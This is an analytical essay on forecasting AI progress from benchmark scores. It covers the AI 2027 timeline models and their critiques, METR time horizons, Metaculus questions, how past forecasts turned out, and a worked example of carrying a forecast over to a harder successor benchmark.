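| 1.4 | over 100% | never |

The curve's ceiling matters only moderately within the range Lifland and Jurkovic tried, but a great deal just below it. The RE-Bench paper's estimates of the highest possible scores average 1.67, which Lifland and Jurkovic report but don't use as the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.67, the remaining distance is about 40% longer than with 2.0.

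### From the benchmark to real research

The second half of the method lists what an AI with a score of 1.5 would still lack. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied the third set of estimates.

| Still missing at 1.5 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
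| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The simulation shortened these periods by assuming that better AI would speed up research. Even so, most of the predicted wait for a superhuman coder comes after the RE-Bench milestone. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for that milestone, and FutureSearch's essay *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* describes it as a rough point of agreement. Yet Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Jurkovic's median was 2027.

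Several of these estimates relied little on data. For work without tests or clear instructions, Lifland guessed that removing repeated attempts would set models back by 1 to 18 months. Lifland multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are vaguer still, and then by 10 to 50%, because the earlier milestones would already have covered much of the distance. This gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

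A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the whole approach, arguing that people are bad at listing what a task requires and tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A respondent there argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real research, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The "anything else" row is meant to allow for gaps people fail to list, and FutureSearch's figure in that row is nearly five times Jurkovic's.

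### The dispute over the curve

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, tried letting software choose the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve. The fitted curve was already almost flat at the current scores. Early data can't determine such a limit, as the third section explained, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess it. titotal pointed out that the date seemed insensitive to the guess only because every limit they tried was well above the threshold. With a limit of 1.4, models would never get there.

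More damagingly, the code didn't use the curve at all. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. The write-up listed the ranges, as titotal later acknowledged, but readers could easily have believed the benchmark scores produced the final dates.

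titotal also ran the model's assumed research speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3 to 30%.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that a curve with a maximum of about 0.5 deserves no weight when reference solutions score 1.0. They defended adjusting the dates by judgement but agreed that they should have explained this better. They also accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons. They offered titotal $500 for the corrections but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

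The reply is convincing about the ceiling, since the ceiling can't be lower than the score of a known solution. But if the code ignores the fit, changes in RE-Bench scores could affect the forecast only by changing the forecasters' minds. Lifland's May 2025 revision, which involved no new benchmark results, moved this method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single cause was a new treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

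### A time horizon that becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extended METR's trend in 80% time horizons until it reached the length each thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic required 1.5 months of working time and Lifland ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but set a higher threshold for METR's tasks because those tasks are cleaner and the people METR timed were not the best engineers at an AI company.

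The trend started at 15 minutes in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would then take 10% less time than the one before. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α the reduction, the time horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With these figures, that is after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula gives no meaningful result for later dates. When titotal entered 2030, it returned a complex number.

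The table shows what this does to the threshold, leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Required 80% time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Any length | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold comes 28 months after Jurkovic's if doubling times are constant, but only eight months after if they shrink. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times has therefore almost fixed the date before choosing a threshold. The starting point also has little effect on the most likely date. When a Reddit user changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings, the simulation's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting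 point that far should also lower the probability that doubling times shrink.

The curve assumes that each doubling of task length is easier than the last by a fixed percentage. The argument for this is that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to add less difficulty than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because there are many tutorials for short jobs but few records of year-long ones.

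METR's data aren't enough to determine whether the doubling time of AI time horizons is shrinking. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that matched the past data about equally well, but the time horizon becomes infinite by 2030 on one and reaches only a few months on the other. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found the alternative less plausible. They updated their model to make shrinking doubling times more likely at longer time horizons and to allow for uncertainty in the rate of shrinking.

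An infinite time horizon would mean that a model was no less likely to succeed at longer tasks, not that its ability was unlimited. A model that completed 85% of projects of every length would have an infinite 80% time horizon, but it would still fail at 15% of projects and might have no abilities that people lack.

### Endpoints without a test score

The AI Futures Project has since moved away from time horizons as endpoints. Its next model forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One change was a cut in the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the forecast forward by about six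 months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at leading companies. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The table varies the present uplift and the uplift for an Automated Coder.

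| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift required | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | spring 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure used in the full model, delays the predicted date by less than four months. The starting value affects the date far more. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, while Kokotajlo treats the 1.04 at the bottom of METR's estimates as roughly a lower bound. The threshold is easier to agree on than a time horizon, but the current level is much harder to measure than a test score.

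In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define two endpoints by comparing AI with human experts rather than by benchmark scores. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their simple extrapolations put the first endpoint between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings at Anthropic, puts it in February 2027. They all expect it during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of reaching the second before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

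Such endpoints can't saturate, but no company will dismiss its researchers to test whether it has crossed one. Forecasters have to rely on indirect questions, and the answers vary. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, compares informal polls at Anthropic, where reported speed-ups reached 12-fold, with a survey at OpenAI. The median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. A seven-fold speed-up would mean that a company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI. The baselines differ, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, so part of the gap is real. Still, a range this wide leaves the distance to the endpoint very uncertain.

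Tadepalli also objects that evidence about automated AI research doesn't establish when the second endpoint will arrive, since that endpoint may need data from many other fields. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the date depends heavily on how fast AI's judgement about hard-to-measure research goals improves. A model derived from the AI Futures Project's puts the second endpoint in June 2027 if that judgement improves as fast as AI's other research skills, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of the speed. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. He also warns that people who discuss timelines often have different endpoints in mind, ranging from a particular capability to the point where human decisions no longer matter.

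### A forecasting question that outlived its tests

Named tests avoid this vagueness, but they age. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a well-known question on a public forecasting site. Its author, Anthony, opened it in January 2020. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
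- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- score in the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

In early 2026, Mollick wrote that AI had met all but the last criterion, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single model that can also explain its answers across the tasks.

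Each test has also become harder to apply. The Loebner Prize is no longer held, so the site's administrators had to infer from old transcripts what its judges would have demanded. A judge can now identify most chatbots by asking for something the developer's rules forbid, which shows little about general ability. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it stays within the limit on SAT exams. AI companies also have little reason to spend money on the test that uses a 1984 video game.

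In February 2025 the forecasters' median was 2026. The Metaculus median was 16 April 2027 by September and 17 October 2027 by October. The predicted date became more than a year later over eight months, even though models kept improving. The forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, or they may have doubted that anyone would run the tests.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will run a test on a model by a given date, and a 70% chance that the model will pass if they do. The chance of a recorded pass is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A reader who takes 42% as an estimate of AI's ability will be far too pessimistic.

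### Rules that still work when the test is gone

A forecasting question that uses a benchmark should name the exact version. A threshold of 50% on FrontierMath meant something quite different before Epoch AI corrected flawed problems in the benchmark. Testing conditions also matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the surrounding software. Lifland and Jurkovic's RE-Bench threshold could be met only by an AI that cost no more per task than a person.

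A forecasting question should specify who decides whether the threshold has been met. *When will the first general AI system*, a stronger version of the Metaculus question, can be resolved in three ways: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The vote can settle the question even if nobody runs the tests. But whichever of the three happens first resolves the question, so an overconfident developer could cause it to be resolved years too early.

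A forecast question based on a benchmark threshold needs a fallback test and a separate outcome for "no longer measured", in case testers stop running the benchmark. Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models when the highest score was 95.45%. A question on whether its leaderboard would show 97% by the end of 2026 would now almost certainly resolve "no", whatever the models can do. Cancelling such questions biases the forecasting record in a different way. Testers tend to retire a benchmark because models have become good at it, so the cancelled questions include many cases of fast progress.

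The best model has solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. A question that meets these conditions could ask whether one model will solve at least 34 of the original 68 before 2028, in Epoch AI's own runs, at $300 per problem. If Epoch AI removes a problem, the threshold becomes half of the remaining problems. If Epoch AI stops testing, an evaluator named in advance repeats the run with the best public model. If that is impossible, the question resolves as "no longer measured", and forecasters can give that outcome its own probability.

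### When low scores can no longer rule out danger

AI developers also use thresholds to decide whether a model is safe to release. They test it on tasks that it would have to master before it could do something dangerous, and if it fails them, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If a model fails all of 20 independent tasks, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below 14%, provided they got its best performance. If it passes all 20, the test can no longer help them decide whether it is dangerous.

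In April 2026, a METR employee argued in a personal essay that developers were running out of tests that models still fail. Anthropic had used automated evaluations to show that earlier models were below its next risk level for AI research, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of them, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The employee predicted that by mid-2027, if the current pace continued, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models.

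The essay considers several substitutes. Harder tests are possible, but timing people on long tasks is expensive, and models might master the tasks before the tests were ready. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people are closer to the real concern, but they take months, during which a company may release several models. Outside forecasters may know too little, and the public may distrust a survey of a company's own staff. Independent assessors with access to confidential information could avoid both problems if people trusted them. METR later made such an assessment at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the best evidence.

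Commenters proposed testing models on unsolved problems, whose solutions no model can have memorised, and giving each new batch to several models at once. This works well for comparing models but badly for ruling out danger. A test can rule out danger only if it is easier than the dangerous task, and a model that solves no open problem in mathematics might still be able to automate a junior researcher's job. Commenters also suggested pilot studies on real work that someone needs done anyway, which would be more relevant but would carry real risk if the task were dangerous.

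The essay's last point is harder to answer. Every substitute is a way of showing that AI is not yet dangerous, and an accurate measurement can't show that once AI becomes dangerous. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what should trigger a new assessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A trigger remains useful after models cross it, as long as someone has already agreed on what to do at that point.

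### Starting from the task instead of the trend

Trends are least useful for tasks that AI can't do at all. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that a straight line through scores near zero could put success decades or centuries away, although scores often rise suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 was a later example. Erdil also cites a 2016 list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation, three of the abilities people cared about most by 2025.

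Erdil would start with how hard a task is, using the human brain as proof that the task can be solved. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so learning takes around 10²⁴ operations. Because the genome is small, the brain's learning algorithm should fit in well under 100 megabytes, and physical limits suggest that evolution needed far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find it. AI developers already have enough computing power to match what the brain uses to run and learn, and enough data for most tasks. By this reasoning, they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's.

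Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find such an algorithm. Erdil assumes that the answer is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between the total developers have used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

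The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the lower end of Erdil's own range, changes it from 20% to 16%. Setting the upper end at 10⁴⁰ instead changes it from 20% to 30%, and no data favour one upper end over the other. The even spread across orders of magnitude is also an assumption, made for lack of a better one. "Human-level AI" is another endpoint defined in words, so it is hard to decide when AI has reached it.

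The method may be better at predicting the order in which AI will master tasks than when it will master them. Evolution had a very long time to refine perception and movement but very little to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects AI to overtake people at science sooner than at physical work. Forecasters can use this order to choose which new tests to watch while scores are still near zero. Erdil accepts that extending the trend is often more reliable for tasks on which AI already has some competence.

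## How benchmark forecasts have turned out

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, started a forecasting contest on it and three other tests. Forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions, predicted what the best score on each test would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that a Google model called Minerva had scored 50.3% by June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

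The forecasters were also too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. They predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. This result and the previous one both fell in the far tails of their probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video test, but slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures whether small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a model.

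Minerva came out on the day the MATH question closed. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing explains some of the miss, but not all of it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

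Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reported a best MATH score of 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published a year earlier. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU score. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with strong records on earlier questions) had at first put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, because they had overlooked Minerva. Steinhardt ranked them below the tournament's AI experts. The tournament's questions covered only 2024 and 2030, however, so Steinhardt had to judge both groups against Metaculus's newer forecast instead of an actual result.

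### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest ran a larger exercise, asking people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

In the table, the last column assumes that scores rose at a steady pace in logits over the year.

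| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in logits | Forecast score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high | 0.5 too high | 5 to 13 months late, or never |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 1.0 too low | 6 months early |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 too low | 0.6 too low | 3 months early |
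| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 too low | under 0.1 too low | on time |

On RE-Bench, where scores aren't percentages, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. That result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested models might have done better.

Forecasters did worst on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Judging by the reasons a few dozen of them gave, some argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. In July, OSWorld's makers changed most of the tasks in that test of simple computer use, so the forecasters had predicted scores on what was largely a different test.

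The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was nearly perfect partly because two opposite errors offset each other. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 24% while the survey was open, and the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, and Epoch AI never measured o3 above 18.7%.

Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained the result varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly what good calibration would give. But everyone was predicting the same five numbers, so one surprising model release could have made most of the ranges wrong.

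### Forecasts for 2026

Todd made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of LEAP, a forecasting panel, and scored them in October 2026. For FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both.

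The 32% forecast is strange, given what people already knew. The AI Digest's forecasters had predicted 40% for a date a year earlier. GPT-5, which came out in the month of Todd's forecast, solved 29% of the problems in a typical run, so a forecast of 32% implied a gain of three points in 16 months. Todd calls the forecasts rushed and gives two reasons for the miss. First, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and so picked numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In logits, those rises are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

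Todd did better on time horizons. Most panel members expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October that still seemed on track. But Naam puts the figure for 1 September at 26.7 hours, and if that is right, Todd's forecast was also far too low.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is easier to check, because it specified what METR would report. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then just under five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, and her new guess was over 100 hours. The estimate of 12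 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was very noisy, so she relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

Faisal puts the latest time horizon, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, they would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. On that trend, models passed 24 hours around June, six months before Cotra's date, and will pass 100 hours about a month after that date. These estimates are rough because METR changed its tasks.

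Cotra also listed ten things that AI might do during 2026, giving five of them an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20% each. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the list as of 13 August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a passable visual novel. None of the harder five had clearly happened, though Cotra thought AI had met the spirit of the one about publishing a mathematics paper. The probabilities imply five successes on average by the end of the year, and AI had four by mid-August if the visual novel and the mathematics paper both count. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but that estimate depends on how one counts the near misses.

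The largest forecasting error in Todd's review concerns a milestone that no benchmark score measures. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because of a belief that performance on hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, was a poor predictor of original work.

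### Fast progress that came late

Some forecasters have also expected too much. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes what this might have looked like by August: a 50% time horizon of eight hours, a mostly saturated SWE-bench Verified, and 75 to 80% on Cybench. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

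Progress then sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, six months later than in the fast scenario. At 170 days per doubling, models would have reached 40 hours in July 2027, but GPT-6 Astra got there about ten months sooner. Greenblatt had only called the fast scenario plausible, so counting it as a failed forecast would be harsh. But Greenblatt responded to one slow half-year by adopting a trend that soon proved too slow.

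*AI 2027* overshot more clearly. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. One of its authors explained, in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), that "mid-2025" meant the end of August. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80% and says Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly met the forecast a month late, with 82% on 29 September. The two scores for Opus 4.1 presumably differ because the testers ran the benchmark differently.

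The AI Futures Project also estimated that events across the whole scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. For 80% time horizons, the pace was 66% of that in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and 104% of that in the corrected curve, which was lower.

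By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had written that if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. They hadn't graded this quantity before, so it doesn't show that the whole scenario is now ahead of schedule.

### Points, logits and months

A forecast of 90% can be too low by at most 10 points. If the result were 99.9%, the score GPT-6 Astra got on ARC-AGI-3, the forecast would miss by 9.9 points but 4.7 logits. Todd's FrontierMath forecast missed by 62 points but only 3.5 logits. The survey's forecasts missed by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13 on OSWorld, but these errors are almost equal in logits because the SWE-bench scores were closer to 100%.

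Near a perfect score, logits can exaggerate the importance of a few questions. On a test with 300 problems, going from 94% to 96% takes only six more correct answers but raises the score by 0.4 logits.

Months are the most useful unit of forecast error for planning, but there are two ways to count them. One is to compare the date the forecast was for with the date when models reached the predicted score. The other is to compare it with the date when the forecaster had expected the score that models actually got.

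| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error in logits | Predicted score arrived | Actual result came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low | on the last day | 3 years before expected |
| Todd: FrontierMath, December 2026 | 32% | 94% (September) | 3.5 too low | 12 to 14 months early | 3½ years before expected |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.7 too high | at least 4 months late | 3 to 4 months after expected |

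The 3½-year figure for FrontierMath comes from a straight line in logits between Todd's 32% at the end of 2026 and 97%, which is assumed to be for the end of 2030. The line passes 94% in April 2030. The two counts differ so much on FrontierMath because progress was faster than Todd expected throughout the period, and the gap kept growing. On MATH, they differ because the score jumped. Hypermind's forecasters correctly predicted the day models would pass 12.7%, but were off by three years on when they would pass 50%.

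### Errors about the test

The survey's median forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was probably too high because forecasters misjudged the benchmark, not the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, below the forecast. Epoch AI had also found that all the models it had ever run had together solved only 87% of the tasks, less than the median forecaster had predicted for a single model.

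The same ceiling explains less of the error in *AI 2027*. If the best score in August 2025 was 74.5%, models were still nine points below the ceiling, and progress that summer was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, regardless of any errors in the answer key. If one counts the 80% score instead, the forecast was five points too high, and the ceiling accounts for only about one of those points.

Correcting a benchmark's flawed problems can change a forecast from too high to too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a score of about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. The version then in use contained flawed problems, so the highest possible score was probably between 57% and 67%. A model that solves 94% of the sound problems would have scored 54 to 63% on that version, making Cotra's forecast about 20 points too high. Epoch AI corrected the problems in June, so the forecast is now 14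 points too low.

Todd's forecast of 32% also referred to the old version, on which the highest possible score was at most 67%. The September result would have exceeded the forecast by at most 31 points on that version, instead of 62. Counting only the sound problems reduces the error from 3.5 logits to between 2.5 and 2.8, so most of it came from underestimating the pace of progress. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had thought 75% a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, although no model could have scored that high on the old version. The researcher later attributed the forecast partly to an overreaction to o3.

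### How much weight the record can bear

These cases include hundreds of forecasters but very few independent tests of forecasting. Scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, and a single model, o3, raised scores on two of them within weeks. Some forecasters also appear in more than one case. Cotra came third in the survey, despite overestimating nearly every benchmark score in it, and Lifland took part in Steinhardt's contest and later helped write *AI 2027*. Treating each year as one test is therefore safer than counting each forecast separately. Progress in 2022 and 2026 beat most predictions, while in 2023 and 2025 the better forecasters were roughly right. Even four years of faster progress than expected would occur by chance one time in 16 if surprises in either direction were equally likely.

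The choice of benchmarks also favours fast progress, because people write forecasting questions about tests that AI companies care about and train their models to do well on. Companies put much less effort into adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than predicted. Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all scored their own forecasts, so the record leaves out forecasters who never scored theirs.

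All the recent cases come from the period of faster progress that began in 2024. Simply extending the newest trend would have worked well in this period. Forecasts of a return to the older pace did worse, including Todd's in August 2025 and the one in the essay *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted a slowdown that hasn't appeared so far. The logistic curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani did worse still. A slowdown would have reversed this ranking, but nobody has yet scored a set of forecasts made just before one.

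## A worked forecast that crosses from one benchmark to the next

The forecast in this section is an illustration. The two tests, the models and the probabilities are invented, except where a source is named.

A forecaster wants to know how well AI models will fix software bugs two years from now. Test A has 500 such tasks. The best model today solves 60% of them, up from 31% for the best model a year ago, a rise of 1.2 logits. Test B came out this month with 200 harder tasks, and no model has solved more than 7% of them.

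### Choosing what to forecast

The forecast should be about repairing software rather than Test A, which may be too easy by then to show how good the models are. Repairing software has no score of its own, so the forecaster predicts a stand-in, the best score on Test B in two years, with fixed tools and a fixed budget per task. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audits the public evidence behind AI forecasts and asks for this much detail in any dated forecast. Costa's checklist also covers the test version, the software around the model and the grader.

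### A range for the ceiling

Models fail 200 of Test A's 500 tasks. The forecaster has engineers check 40 of these, and they find five that no correct solution could pass. If the same share of all 200 is faulty, 25 tasks are impossible and the ceiling is 95%. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be from 6 to 22%, which puts the ceiling between 91 and 98%. The forecaster widens this to 90–100%, because engineers can miss faults and a model may pass a faulty task by luck.

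| Assumption about Test A | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100%, 1.2 logits a year | 60% | 83% | 94% |
| Ceiling 90%, 1.2 logits a year | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| Ceiling 90%, slope re-estimated | 60% | 79% | 87% |

The table includes the last row because the ceiling also affects the measured trend. With a ceiling of 90%, the rise from 31% to 60% is 1.33 logits instead of 1.2. A forecaster who changes the ceiling but keeps the old slope mixes two assumptions about the ceiling, though here that changes the forecast by only one percentage point.

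The models will be close to the ceiling in two years under any of these assumptions, so the forecast has to move to Test B.

### From Test A to Test B

Four models have taken both tests. For each one, the forecaster subtracts its logit on B from its logit on A.

| Model released | Score on A | Score on B | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months ago | 42% | 4% | 2.9 |
| 5 months ago | 48% | 7% | 2.5 |
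| 2 months ago | 55% | 4% | 3.4 |
| This month | 60% | 6% | 3.2 |

The average gap is 3.0, so the forecaster treats B as 3 logits harder than A. The best model's logit on A is 0.4, so its estimated logit on B is −2.6, which is a score of 7%. Adding 1.2 logits a year gives a score of 20% after one year, 45% after two and 73% after three.

The gaps vary from model to model, so the average is uncertain. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters with two, four or twelve shared models, assuming the gaps vary equally widely in each case.

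| Models that took both tests | 80% range for B's difficulty | Score on B in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 27 to 65% |
| 4 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 38 to 53% |
| 12 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 41 to 49% |

Real successor benchmarks often start with less data than this. Judged by o3's scores alone, ARC-AGI-2 was at least 3.6 logits harder than ARC-AGI-1, but the gap could be any amount larger because o3's score on ARC-AGI-2 was given only as "under 3%".

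An error in A's ceiling partly cancels out in the forecast for B. With a ceiling of 90%, the best model's logit on A rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but the gap between the tests also grows, from 3.0 to 3.2, because the same correction applies to all four shared models. Together, these changes raise the forecast for B in two years only from 45% to 47%. The steeper slope has a larger effect and raises it to 54%.

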